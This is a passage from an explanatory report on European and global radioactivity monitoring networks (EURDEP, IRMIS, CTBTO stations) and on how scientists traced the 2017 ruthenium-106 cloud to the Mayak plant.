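Fukushima exposed the other main gap, which was in sharing air sampler measurements. Peak concentrations over Europe were 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than after Chernobyl, so the Commission asked participants for these measurements. About 12 countries sent them in the EURDEP format. Another 17 had them only in other formats, and JRC staff converted some of these by hand. The staff eventually had most of the air measurements made in Europe in the first two months, but collecting them took a lot of labour for a system meant to be fast.

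Eight years later, in February 2019, the situation was better but still poor. Sangiorgi and colleagues found that 14 countries exchanged data on individual radionuclides, and nine of them regularly sent air concentrations. The nine included Germany, Finland and Norway, but not France, Sweden or Poland. The priority list for these reports has seven radionuclides, including iodine-131 and caesium-137. Ruthenium-106 is not on the list, although countries submitted their ruthenium results in 2017.

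Delay is as much of a problem as coverage. Most air samplers work offline. Someone changes the filter once or twice a week and takes it to a laboratory, and the result can reach EURDEP more than a week later. Probes that identify radionuclides on the spot, like those BfS has near nuclear installations, are much faster but not sensitive enough to help with a distant accident. Laboratory results for air, water and food also go into a separate JRC database that goes back to 1984. *European data portal for radioactivity in the environment* (Bogucarskis, De Felice and colleagues, 2016) describes this database as the routine counterpart to EURDEP's real-time data, but it is of little use in the first days of an accident.

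For example, smoke from a forest fire in the Chernobyl exclusion zone, the contaminated area around the plant, carried old caesium into the air. The press reported small increases as far away as Norway and Greece. But according to the Joint Research Centre, the dose-rate stations on EURDEP registered only a slight rise close to the fire.

### The worldwide system in Vienna

In 2010 the European Commission and the IAEA agreed to extend the exchange beyond Europe. Their memorandum, annexed to the *Commission Decision of 15 July 2010* (2010), planned a global system based on EURDEP's technology, for "verification and other emergency purposes". The memorandum creates no legal obligation, and either side can end it with 60 days' notice. The IAEA eventually built its own system, the International Radiation Monitoring Information System (IRMIS). World Nuclear News' *International radiation mapping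 system launched by IAEA* (2016) reported the launch in June 2016. EURDEP has supplied IRMIS with European data since 2014, when IRMIS was still in development, and acts as its regional hub.

By July 2023, IRMIS covered more than 6,000 monitoring stations in 48 countries, and the IAEA was adding Moldova, to which it had lent eight stations (IAEA, 2023). Albania and Georgia have joined since. Most of the stations are probably European, given how many EURDEP has. In 2023, the countries sharing readings through IRMIS included the United States, Russia, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, but not China, India, Pakistan or South Korea, all of which run nuclear power plants. An accident outside Europe could therefore happen in a country that shares no readings and has few neighbours that do. The Gulf states have had their own version of EURDEP since 2025, which the JRC adapted for them (Joint Research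 Centre, *EXTRA-EURDEP GCC Press Release*, 2025).

IRMIS has the same limits as EURDEP, and looser rules. The IAEA says it is not an early warning system. Countries submit routine readings voluntarily and share emergency data when they "deem it necessary". The IAEA can still use it to assess radiation levels in a country from outside. After the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, its director general cited IRMIS data when he said that radiation in the Gulf region remained normal, in a statement reprinted by Counter-IED Report. When Russia cut Ukraine off from radiation readings at Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant in 2023, IAEA staff there copied the figures from the sensors by hand and sent them to Vienna for a system open to all member states, according to Rubryka's *Russia stops sharing data on radiation levels at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2023).

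## Air samplers and the CTBTO radionuclide stations

An air sampler can detect clouds too thin for a dose-rate station because it collects material for hours or days before anyone measures it. A high-volume sampler that draws in 500 cubic metres of air an hour filters 12,000 cubic metres in a day. If the air contained 0.1 becquerels of ruthenium-106 per cubic metre, the filter would collect around 1,000 becquerels in a day, which a laboratory could measure in minutes.

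National laboratories have used such samplers since the era of atmospheric bomb tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which is preparing to verify compliance with a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, has placed them around the world.

### From air to gamma spectrum

The CTBTO's *Radionuclide monitoring* describes the daily routine at its stations. A pump forces air through a filter that retains more than 85% of the particles reaching it. After a day, the operator or an automatic mechanism replaces the filter. The used filter "cools" for 24 hours, and then a detector measures it for another 24 hours. The station sends the resulting gamma-ray spectrum to Vienna.

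Cooling means waiting for natural radioactivity on the filter to decay. Any filter collects the decay products of radon and of thoron, a related gas from thorium in the ground, and on a fresh filter their radiation hides that of everything else. *Radionuclide Measurments for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, by Arthur, Bowyer and colleagues, describes a filter that was measured first at the sampling station in Richland, Washington, and again ten days later in a laboratory. The station measured 40 becquerels of lead-212, a thoron product, and 32 of beryllium-7, which cosmic rays produce in the upper atmosphere. By the second measurement, the lead had fallen below the laboratory's detection limit of 0.2 becquerels. The beryllium had dropped to 27.85 becquerels, almost exactly as expected from its half-life of 53 days, so the two instruments agreed.

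Lead-212 has a half-life of 10.6 hours, so a day's cooling reduces it to about a fifth. A longer wait would reduce it further but would also delay the report and let the short-lived products of a recent release decay.

The detector is a crystal of very pure germanium. When a gamma ray deposits all its energy in the crystal, it produces an electrical pulse proportional to that energy, and a computer sorts the pulses by size into a spectrum. Each radionuclide appears in the spectrum as one or more narrow peaks. Caesium-137 has its peak at 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy), and beryllium-7 at 478 keV. The position of a peak identifies the radionuclide, and the number of counts in it shows how much there is.

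Some peaks lie very close together. Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues, in *Is there a potential for further enhancing IDC spectrum analysis methods*, give the example of technetium-99m, a possible sign of fission, at 140.5 keV. Germanium-75m, which forms inside the detector crystal, has a peak at 139.7 keV. Analysts can tell the two apart by looking for molybdenum-99, which decays into technetium-99m. Gamma spectrometry also misses radionuclides that emit few or no gamma rays, such as strontium-90, which a laboratory has to separate chemically before measuring it.

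### The smallest amount a filter can reveal

The network defines its sensitivity in terms of barium-140, a fission product with a half-life of 12.8 days. The required detection limit is 10 to 30 microbecquerels (millionths of a becquerel) per cubic metre. *Radionuclide Detection Threshold in the Lop Nor Region* (Robbins, Rynes and Eisenbrey, 2002) used the upper figure. For 12,000 cubic metres of air, that range corresponds to 0.12 to 0.36 becquerels on the filter, or at most about one decay every three seconds. The Richland filter held more than a hundred times as much lead-212.

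Even when there is no barium, natural radioactivity is expected to produce B counts under the barium peak. The decision threshold is 1.645 √B counts above B, like the decision line for dose-rate stations. Kalinowski and colleagues take these definitions from a 1968 paper by Lloyd Currie.

The simple rule of 3.3 standard deviations ignores the chance variation in the signal itself. With that variation included, the smallest detectable signal of S counts must satisfy

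S = 1.645 √B + 1.645 √(B + S)

which solves to

S = 2.71 + 3.29 √B

The 2.71 is the only difference from the simple rule, and it matters only when the background is a few counts. To convert the detection limit into a concentration, the analyst divides by everything that lies between a becquerel in the air and a count in the peak:

concentration = S / (E × I × t × V)

E is the share of gamma rays of that energy that the detector registers in full, I is the share of decays that emit such a gamma ray, t is the counting time in seconds, and V is the volume of air.

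About 24% of barium-140 decays emit a gamma ray at 537 keV. If the detector registers 3% of these and 2,500 background counts lie under the peak, both plausible values for such a station, the detection limit is 2.71 + 3.29 × √2,500, or 167 counts. One becquerel on the filter would produce 0.03 × 0.244 × 86,400, or 632 counts in a day, so 167 counts correspond to 0.26 becquerels. Spread over 12,000 cubic metres of air, that is 22 microbecquerels per cubic metre. Allowing for particles that pass through the filter and barium that decays before and during the count raises the limit to about 29, just inside the requirement. On a day with a lot of thoron in the air, the background would be higher and the station could fail to meet it.

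According to Kalinowski and colleagues, analysts count any value above the decision threshold as a detection, because using the higher detection limit would too often lead them to conclude that nothing was there. Values near the threshold are imprecise, with an uncertainty of about 60% at the threshold, 30% at the detection limit and 10% at six times the threshold.

The data centre in Vienna looks for 84 relevant radionuclides in every particle spectrum. If it tested each one separately with a 5% chance of a false positive, an ordinary filter would produce about four false detections. Many radionuclides have several peaks that must appear together, which rules out some of these, and analysts check the rest. Even so, Kalinowski and colleagues write that the calculated thresholds tend to be too low, which causes false positives. They also show a sample in which the station missed caesium-137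 after counting for 24 hours, but a laboratory found it by counting the same filter for 72 hours.

### National laboratories and the Ring of Five

Many national laboratories collect their filters weekly, which suits their work because they mostly track long-term levels and look for traces that no emergency system would detect. A laboratory with the same detector and sampler as above could collect for seven days, wait until most of the natural activity has decayed, and count for three days. If the background rate falls to a tenth, the detection limit drops from 22 to about 0.6 microbecquerels per cubic metre.

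A weekly filter gives only the average for the week. If a cloud passed on a single day, the other six days of clean air would dilute it sevenfold. The weekly filter would still be about five times as sensitive to that cloud as a daily filter, but it wouldn't show which day the cloud came. Tracing the air back to its origin requires that date, so a daily filter can be more useful despite its worse detection limit.

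Laboratories can partly make up for this by comparing results. In the 1980s, institutes in Sweden, West Germany, Finland, Norway and Denmark began exchanging measurements of trace radioactivity in air, and became known as the Ring of Five. The group kept its name as it grew to more than 20 countries. It remains informal, with no treaty and no duty to reply. A laboratory that finds something unusual writes to the others, which can check their own filters, change them early or measure them for longer.

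That informality helps when the levels are harmless. A concentration of a few microbecquerels per cubic metre would never trigger an official notification, but scientists in the Ring can compare findings at that level within days. Most of them work for government institutes, though, and each institute decides what to make public.

### A worldwide network for a different purpose

The CTBTO's samplers belong to the International Monitoring System (IMS), which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. Most of the stations detect the shock of an explosion through the ground, the oceans or the air. They can locate a blast but cannot show whether it was nuclear, so the system also has 80 radionuclide stations to determine that. The treaty provides for xenon samplers at 40 of them, and *Radionuclide measurements of the international monitoring system* (Goodwin, Davies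 and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts 120 sensors at 80 locations. The paper adds that the basic method has hardly changed in 25 years.

If the eighty stations were spread evenly over the planet, they would be about 2,500 km apart, compared with 20 km in Germany's basic dose-rate grid. A release halfway between two of them would take almost two days to reach either one, even in a 30 km/h wind blowing straight towards it. In practice, debris from an explosion can take days or weeks to arrive, according to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. The stations are closer together near the equator, because the air there mostly rises instead of carrying material sideways.

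Processing adds another two to three days, because each filter collects air for a day and then spends two days cooling and being counted. A computer in Vienna then issues an automatic report, and an analyst's reviewed report follows about three days after the sample was complete. The IMS is therefore too slow to give people living near an accident a first warning, but it can show distant states that a release took place and what was in it.

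### Five levels

The data centre sorts each particle sample into one of five levels, which the CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* describes as follows.

| Level | What the sample contains | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Only natural radionuclides | Routine reporting |
| 3 | Artificial radionuclides that are typical for that station | Routine reporting |
| 4 | A radionuclide relevant to the treaty | Closer analysis |
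| 5 | Possibly several radionuclides that a nuclear explosion produces | Closer analysis, and two laboratories re-measure the sample |

The level depends on the station's history as well as on the sample. Some European stations still pick up caesium-137 from Chernobyl, so a small amount is normal there but would stand out at a station that had never recorded any. Accounting for history reduces the number of alerts, but a small new release of a familiar radionuclide could pass as normal at stations that regularly detect it.

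The laboratories may take seven days to analyse a level 5 sample. Their detectors have less background noise than the stations' detectors, and by the time the sample arrives, most of its natural activity has decayed, as on the Richland filter. Two laboratories work independently, so a faulty detector or calibration mistake at one of them cannot determine the result alone.

The scheme is designed for detecting nuclear explosions, but a reactor accident releases many of the same fission products. A sample containing fresh iodine, barium and caesium would probably reach level 5 whatever its source. The network can therefore flag a serious accident without modification, although its analysts must still determine that the source was an accident.

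### Signed data and what a signature proves

Local institutions operate the stations under contract to the CTBTO, so a station might record a release by the government that hosts it. The CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* lists two safeguards. Each station adds a digital signature to its data, and the equipment enclosures carry devices that reveal tampering. The signature is a code computed from the data with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the data. The communications network also uses satellite time stamps, which make it hard to pass off an old, clean spectrum as a new one.

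Because the data are signed, an altered spectrum would fail the check in Vienna. This is a stronger guarantee than EURDEP offers, since countries can overwrite their own readings there.

A digital signature on a station's data does not prove that the sampler drew in outside air, so the enclosures need protection too. It also cannot ensure that a station sends data, and several Russian stations stopped sending it after an accident in August 2019. Stations transmit data on their own condition as well, which helps the staff in Vienna distinguish a power cut from an unexplained gap in transmission.

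### Xenon, and the plants that imitate a bomb

A well-contained underground test may release no particles, because the solid fission products stick to the rock. Xenon, a noble gas, reacts with almost nothing, so some of it can seep to the surface over hours or weeks. The samplers pump air through charcoal, isolate the xenon and measure four radioactive forms of it: xenon-131m, xenon-133m, xenon-133 and xenon-135. Many of the instruments count only decays in which an electron and a gamma ray appear at the same moment. Few other sources produce such pairs, so the background is only a few counts.

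Robbins and colleagues tested how well this would work for Lop Nor, China's former test site. They used weather data to simulate a release on the 1st and 16th of each month in 2001, assuming that 10% of the xenon escaped and that stations could detect 1 millibecquerel (a thousandth of a becquerel) of xenon-135 per cubic metre. The planned stations would have detected a one-kiloton explosion in only eight or nine of the 24 cases (the paper's text and table differ by one). In two cases, even a 1,000-kiloton explosion might have gone undetected.

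This is because xenon-135 has a half-life of nine hours, so less than a thousandth of it remains after four days. Particles did much better and were detectable below one kiloton in every period, but only because the calculation assumed that 0.1% of them escaped. The paper describes its escape fractions as intuitive estimates and its results as accurate to a factor of ten at best. It modelled the network as planned, and better xenon samplers have since come into use.

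Xenon-133 has a half-life of just over five days, so it lasts long enough to reach the stations, but the air always contains some of it. Each nuclear power reactor releases around 5 billion becquerels a day in normal operation, and about a dozen plants that make isotopes for hospitals each release far more. In models of the network, these medical plants account for most of the xenon-133 at most stations.

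Arthur and colleagues ran a xenon sampler for 18 months in Freiburg, in a region with many reactors. It found xenon-133 on nearly every day, at an average of 1 to 2 millibecquerels per cubic metre, and levels sometimes exceeded 100 for a few hours. The sampler could detect as little as 0.10 to 0.15 millibecquerels per cubic metre, but a nuclear test that added 1 to Freiburg's air would have produced a reading within the normal range.

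Ratios between the four forms of xenon can help distinguish nuclear explosions from civil releases. As with caesium-134, the longer-lived xenon-131m has time to build up in reactor fuel but not in an explosion. Kalinowski and colleagues plot the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 against that of xenon-133m to xenon-131m, and explosions fall in a different part of the graph from civil releases. In one Freiburg sample, xenon-135 was twice as abundant as xenon-133, which happens only after a nuclear explosion or when a reactor starts up. The ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 fitted a reactor start-up.

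This test has trouble telling medical-isotope plants from bombs, because the plants irradiate uranium for only a few days and process it soon afterwards, so their xenon is nearly as fresh as a bomb's. The graph also requires all four forms of xenon, while a station thousands of kilometres away often detects only xenon-133. Plant operators could measure what leaves their chimneys and send the figures to the CTBTO, but it would then rely on the emitters' own measurements for the background it subtracts.

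The calculation itself can also produce false detections of xenon. Some detectors retain a little gas from the previous sample, which analysts subtract. Kalinowski and colleagues reprocessed 967 pairs of spectra from one detector at Takasaki in Japan. When they always subtracted the leftover gas, they found xenon-131m and xenon-133m more often than when they subtracted nothing, although subtraction should only remove xenon. The data centre changed its method in 2018, and detections of these two forms became rarer. A single faint detection from earlier years should be recalculated before it is cited as evidence.

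The CTBTO is using mobile samplers elsewhere in Japan to study the background around its Takasaki station, which often records xenon. It moved a third sampler to Fukuoka, and that sampler began operating in January 2025. Even when a state announces a test, xenon detected afterwards cannot always be linked to it with certainty. The network detected xenon after North Korea's announced test of February 2013, but scientists who examined the detection judged only that the two were probably connected.

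Analysts can also date a release from the ratio of two radionuclides if they know the starting ratio. When the two decay independently, the ratio changes at a known rate. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of 39 days and ruthenium-106 one of about a year, so the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 halves every 44 days. Because both are the same element, weather and chemistry do not separate them as they travel.

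### Who gets the data, and who judges

States that have signed the treaty receive the raw data and reports through secure accounts, and the CTBTO emphasises that the data belong to them. It reports what the stations measured and uses atmospheric transport models to estimate where the air came from. Each member state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

This arrangement means the organisation doesn't have to accuse a member, and it prevents any single state from controlling the evidence. A government that doubts another's account can download the same spectra as everyone else and have its own scientists analyse them. The CTBTO encourages each state to set up a national data centre and supplies the software. Since 2022, 17 states have set up or revived such centres with its help, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Many smaller countries still lack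 the equipment or staff.

The public has much less access to the data than states that have signed the treaty. Researchers can apply for free access to selected data, and at the end of 2025 there were 28 active contracts with 60 users in 13 countries. A journalist who wanted a station's recent readings would depend on a government choosing to publish them. Like EURDEP, the IMS is independent of the state responsible for a release, but it still depends on governments. States that have not signed, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, have no right to the data either.

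### Accidents and the lesson of Fukushima

The treaty covers nuclear explosions, not reactor accidents. In 1998, while the system was still under construction, Mason, Bohner and Williams described it as also suitable for radiological emergencies, public health monitoring and research. But the organisation's rules had no comparable provision for sharing the data with the agencies that deal with accidents.

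In March 2011 the CTBTO's stations tracked the release from Fukushima around the northern hemisphere, where traces were detectable nearly everywhere within about two weeks. Member states wanted the IAEA and the World Health Organization to have the results, and the CTBTO shared them. It has since joined the Inter-Agency Committee on Radiological and Nuclear Emergencies, through which international organisations coordinate their response to accidents, so it will know where to send its findings in the next emergency.

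The CTBTO's mandate did not change, and the data still belong to the member states. The CTBTO now describes tracking accidental releases as one of the system's additional benefits. Data sharing has gone further for tsunami warning. By the end of 2025, 22 states had signed agreements with the CTBTO that give their warning centres seismic and ocean data in near real time. Radionuclide data are more sensitive because, after an accident, they may contradict a member state's official account.

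### Stations, treaty and money in 2026

At the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 73 of the 80 radionuclide stations. Contracts for four more were under negotiation, and work on the other three had not started. It had installed 32 of the 40 xenon systems and certified 26. Of the 16 laboratories, 14 were certified for particles but only five for xenon. Across the whole IMS, 307 of 337 facilities were certified. In late 2026 the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, still put the certified share at more than 90% in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview with Chernenko for the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

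Certified stations sometimes fail. In 2025 the CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were about to, at least ten of which were radionuclide stations. These included Takasaki, the closest to Fukushima, and others in Canada, China, New Zealand and Russia.

The treaty is still not in force, 30 years after it opened for signature. At the end of 2025 it had 187 signatories, and Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* gives 178 ratifications. It cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it, and AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026) lists the nine that have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

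The samplers operate provisionally until the treaty enters into force, but on-site inspections, the treaty's strongest tool, cannot take place under it before then, even if a station detects suspicious xenon. The CTBTO can only practise them, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries did in Namibia in 2026.

States pay for the system through yearly contributions. The 2026 budget is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million. The CTBTO's accounts count a euro as a dollar, and on that basis the total is the same as in 2025. After inflation that is a cut, while many stations are reaching the end of their planned life. States had paid about 84% of their 2025 contributions by the end of that year, compared with about 95% of the dollar share and 93% of the euro share a year earlier. They also gave up $9.9 million of an earlier surplus to help keep the stations running.

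Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities in the CTBTO's monitoring network. The CTBTO certified the last of Russia's facilities in December 2023, shortly after Moscow withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, told Kommersant that Russia still operates its stations and sends the data to Vienna.

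## Tracing a reading to its source: the ruthenium-106 cloud of 2017

On Monday 2 October 2017, an Italian laboratory told the other members of the Ring of Five that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air in Milan. Most members change their filters on Mondays, so the others could check at once, and laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported it the same day. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiles more than 1,120 measurements of air and about 200 of ground deposits, from some 330 places. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* gives 176 measuring stations in 29 countries for the same study, a figure that may leave out places that measured only deposits.

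The highest reading in Europe was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, at Zimnicea in southern Romania on 30 September. Only monitoring stations in the far west of the continent, including Portugal, Spain and Britain, recorded nothing. The levels were harmless and far too low for dose-rate stations to detect.

Ruthenium-106 is easier to interpret than the xenon that the test-ban network looks for. It has no natural source, and De Meutter, Camps and colleagues report in *Source Localization of Ruthenium-106 Detections in Autumn 2017 Using Inverse Modelling* that it has no measurable global background. Nobody had detected it in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl, not even after Fukushima, so a laboratory that found a few microbecquerels did not have to check whether that was normal for its station. The CTBTO's stations picked up traces as far away as Florida, Kuwait and Mongolia, but Masson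 and colleagues could publish few of those readings because the raw data are confidential.

No government announced an accident, so scientists had to work out the type of facility from the mix of radionuclides, the place and time from weather data, and the size of the release from the readings.

### A cloud of almost pure ruthenium

A damaged reactor releases many fission products at once, as the Swedish filters showed in 1986. In 2017 several laboratories searched their filters for other gamma emitters and, by chemical separation, for plutonium, americium, curium and strontium-90. The absence of anything unusual apart from ruthenium rules out a reactor accident.

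A reprocessing plant could release ruthenium alone. These plants dissolve spent fuel in nitric acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. Most fission products stay in the liquid, but some of the ruthenium turns into ruthenium tetroxide, which boils at 40 °C and leaves with the waste gas, so the plant has to capture it there. About half of the ruthenium on the filters dissolved in water within ten minutes, and the ruthenium evaporated between 700 and 1,000 °C. The solid that ruthenium tetroxide normally leaves behind does not behave entirely this way. Masson and colleagues concluded that several ruthenium compounds had escaped, probably at an advanced stage of reprocessing.

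Hospitals treat eye tumours with small ruthenium-106 sources, each holding less than 10 million becquerels. A steelworks can melt a radioactive source by mistake, as one in Spain did with caesium in 1998, but it would take more than 25 million eye sources to match a release of 250 terabecquerels (TBq, trillions of becquerels), a common estimate for 2017.

Filters at about 15 places also held a trace of ruthenium-103, on average 2.7 becquerels for every 10,000 of ruthenium-106. The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 halves every 44 days after the fuel leaves the reactor. Starting from the ratios in spent fuel from several types of power reactor, Masson and colleagues calculated that the fuel had been out of the reactor for 530 to 590 days. A starting ratio of a little under 2 would take nearly 13 halvings, or about 560 days, to fall to the measured value. An error of a third in the measured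 ratio would change the estimated age by less than four weeks.

Reprocessing plants rarely handle fuel that young because its high radioactivity makes it hard to work with. The French plant at La Hague waits at least four years. But physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy had ordered a very compact source of cerium-144 for a neutrino experiment, and fuel cooled for two years instead of three yields cerium with more than twice the activity per gram. The only plant thought capable of making the source was Mayak, a nuclear complex at Ozersk in the southern Urals, which cancelled the order shortly after the release. A release of 250 TBq would be 7 to 10% of the ruthenium in the fuel needed to make the source. Masson and colleagues found nothing to refute a link between the order and the release, but the timing of the cancellation is circumstantial evidence.

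The two radioactive isotopes cannot show whether the fuel came from a power station or from weapons work. Fuel irradiated only briefly, as in plutonium production for weapons, starts with proportionally more ruthenium-103, so it looks younger than it is. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, therefore measured the stable isotopes of ruthenium, which do not decay. They analysed five filters from one station in Vienna: two from before the cloud, two from after it, and one that ran during it, from 28 September to 4 October 2017. The four filters from before and after the cloud matched natural ruthenium. On the fifth, the isotope ratios differed from natural ones by tens of percent, far more than natural processes can cause in such a heavy element.

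The direction of the shift depends on what fissioned. As fuel ages in a power reactor, it builds up plutonium, which produces more of the heavier ruthenium isotopes than uranium does and accounts for over half the fissions by the end of the fuel's life. Weapons producers remove the fuel before much plutonium has fissioned. The ruthenium on the Vienna filter matched a mixture of natural ruthenium and ruthenium from fuel at the end of its life in a VVER, the Russian design of pressurised-water reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one model, the VVER-440. Many countries run VVERs, but few have a reprocessing plant. The result comes from one filter from the cloud, and Hopp and colleagues did not compare it with fuel from research or heavy-water reactors.

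### Following the air backwards

An analyst runs an atmospheric transport model backwards from a station, starting at an hour when its sampler was running. The model moves an imaginary parcel of air upwind step by step. This produces a back-trajectory, a line on the map with a time and a height at every point.

Masson and colleagues calculated the path of the air reaching Zimnicea at every third hour of 30 September. The air had come from Russia across Ukraine, and two of the paths passed very close to Mayak, at a height of about 500 m, between the evening of 25 September and noon the next day. Mayak is about 2,800 km from Zimnicea in a straight line, which air moving at 25 to 30 km/h covers in that time.

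The two lines reached Zimnicea at about 3 p.m. and 5 p.m. universal time, roughly four to six hours after the sample with the record reading had ended (2 p.m. Romanian time, or 11 a.m. universal time). An error of a few hours is unsurprising after four or five days of travel, because small errors in the wind data add up at each step of the calculation. But it means that one trajectory from one station is weak evidence for a particular plant.

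Romania's network gave better evidence because it changed filters several times a day at several dozen sites. All the eastern stations detected ruthenium on 29 September. The cloud then moved west, the eastern stations stopped detecting it on 1 October, and after 3 October no station in the country did. No site detected it for more than three days, which suggests that the release took less than a day. The cloud was also about 600 km wide, enough to reach stations across much of the country at once. A plume has to travel far to spread that much, and a source inside Romania would have produced a narrow one near its origin.

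Romania's record reading was partly due to this frequent sampling, because weekly filters elsewhere had also drawn in clean air, which lowered their averages. Masson and colleagues therefore recalculated every reading as if each sampler had run for seven days. The Romanian values then no longer stood out, and concentrations were similar from the Urals to southern central Europe.

Trajectories from other countries indicated a similar but less precise location. According to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*, air that reached Hungary had most probably picked up the ruthenium somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. That area is hundreds of kilometres wide and contains more than one nuclear site.

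### From a concentration to an amount

A transport model can also calculate how thinly a release has spread by the time it reaches a station. The dilution factor is the concentration at the station, in becquerels per cubic metre, for each becquerel released. Goodwin, Britton and Davies, in *A Consideration of Radioxenon Detections Around the Korean Peninsula*, use 10⁻¹⁵ per cubic metre as an average for xenon travelling about 1,000 km from North Korea's test site to the Takasaki station in Japan. It is the dilution that would result from mixing the material evenly into a layer of air 1,000 km long, 1,000 km wide and 1 km deep. With a release of 250 TBq, the calculation is:

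2.5 × 10¹⁴ becquerels × 10⁻¹⁵ per cubic metre = 0.25 becquerels per cubic metre

This is 250 millibecquerels, about 1.4 times the highest reading in Europe, which was 176 millibecquerels at Zimnicea. A release of 250 TBq would produce the Zimnicea reading if the dilution factor were 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the true factor were half that, the same reading would mean a release of 500 TBq. Dilution factors vary by several powers of ten with the weather, so the accuracy of an estimate from one station depends on how accurately the model calculates the factor for that station.

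Readings from several stations also help to locate the source. Suppose a release from site A would have a dilution factor of 10⁻¹⁵ at a southern station and 10⁻¹⁶ at a northern one, and a release from site B would have the reverse. The southern station reads 0.25 becquerels per cubic metre and the northern one 0.025. If the source was A, both readings imply a release of 2.5 × 10¹⁴ becquerels. If it was B, the southern reading implies 2.5 × 10¹⁵ becquerels and the northern one 2.5 × 10¹³, so no single release from B fits both readings.

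Inversion does this for hundreds of readings and many possible sources. In compact form the equation is

y = Mx + e

where y is the list of readings and x the unknown release on each day. Each entry in the table M is the dilution factor from a given place and day to a given reading. The term e stands for errors in the weather data, the model and the measurements. The analyst searches for the x that leaves the smallest errors, and repeats the search for each possible place.

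Saunier, Didier and colleagues (2019), at France's radiation protection institute, IRSN, used this method during the event and described it in *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*. They identified the southern Urals as the most likely origin, and Mayak as the nuclear site there that best fitted the readings. They estimated a release of about 250 TBq, mostly on 26 September. The calculated concentration was within a factor of five of the measured one for 72% of the measurements.

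Saunier, Quélo and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of a reconstructed source term to meteorological data and deposition scheme*, then tested how much the result depended on their choices. They treated 336 grid points from eastern Europe to just beyond the Urals as possible sources and calculated a release for each, using more than 1,000 air measurements. Combining these points with two sets of weather data, four assumptions about how ruthenium falls to the ground and 21 possible release days required 56,448 simulations. They also compared two ways of penalising errors. The Gaussian version squares the difference between the calculated and measured concentrations, so high readings dominate. Calculating 50 millibecquerels when the measurement was 100 is penalised 2,500 times as heavily as calculating 1 when the measurement was 2. The log-normal version compares ratios, and with the small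 offset they added for faint readings, it penalises the first error only about three times as heavily.

Places in the southern Urals matched the most readings under every set of assumptions, and the log-normal version narrowed the best-matching area to the region around Mayak. The grid started at 26° east, roughly the longitude of Bucharest, so this calculation did not test sites further west. The evidence against a source there is that the cloud moved west across Romania.

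The amount and date changed a good deal, as these results for a release from Mayak show.

| Weather data | Error assumption | Release, TBq | When most of it escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Météo-France | Gaussian | 481–581 | 23–24 September, with about a quarter on 26–27 September |
| Météo-France | Log-normal | 170–249 | 26–27 September |
| European weather centre (ECMWF) | Gaussian | 367–547 | 24–25 September |
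| European weather centre (ECMWF) | Log-normal | 115–167 | 25–26 September |

The European weather data, which are more detailed, fitted the air readings better. With the log-normal version, 47 to 50% of the calculated concentrations were within a factor of two of the measured ones, compared with 37 or 38% for the French data. The best-fitting calculations therefore give a release well below the 250 TBq that most accounts repeat. In the worked example, a release of 120 TBq would produce 0.12 becquerels per cubic metre instead of 0.25.

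Saunier and colleagues left the deposit measurements out of the inversion and used them afterwards to test the result. In 2019 they reported that calculated and measured deposits agreed, but in 2020 they wrote that the same reconstruction had strongly underestimated deposits in Scandinavia and overestimated them in Hungary. The model did well in predicting a patch of heavy deposits in south-eastern Bulgaria, where rain had fallen as the cloud passed. Plants there held up to several tens of becquerels per kilogram, while those in the dry west of the country held thousandths of a becquerel.

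### Russia's answer

On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 member states in Europe for their measurements and for any source they knew of. All had sent data by 23 November, but none reported an accident or knew of a source. The agency had no power to send inspectors, so it could not investigate further.

On 9 October, the authorities of Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk, two regions in the Urals, ruled out a release on their territory. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that owns Mayak, said that none of its sites had had an incident in September or October. It also pointed to the high readings in Italy, Romania and Ukraine as a sign of where the source might be, according to Inverse's *Radioactive cloud over Europe finally traced to source*. On 21 November, Russia's weather and environment service, Roshydromet, said that it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September. Mayak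 immediately denied being the source. Roshydromet also said that high pressure in those weeks had driven air from the southern Urals towards the Mediterranean and then to northern Europe, which matches the route in the foreign back-trajectories.

In December, Russian officials proposed that a satellite with a ruthenium-powered battery had burned up in the atmosphere. If so, the ruthenium would have come down from above, and mountain stations should have recorded more of it than the valleys. On 2 October the Austrian station on Sonnblick, at 3,105 m, measured 0.17 millibecquerels per cubic metre, while Klagenfurt, the nearest low-altitude station, measured 4.9. Stations on two mountains in Bulgaria and Greece also recorded less than lower stations nearby. Masson and colleagues cite a fourth mountain, the Zugspitze in Germany, but it is not evidence either way because neither its filter nor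 the one in the valley below held detectable ruthenium.

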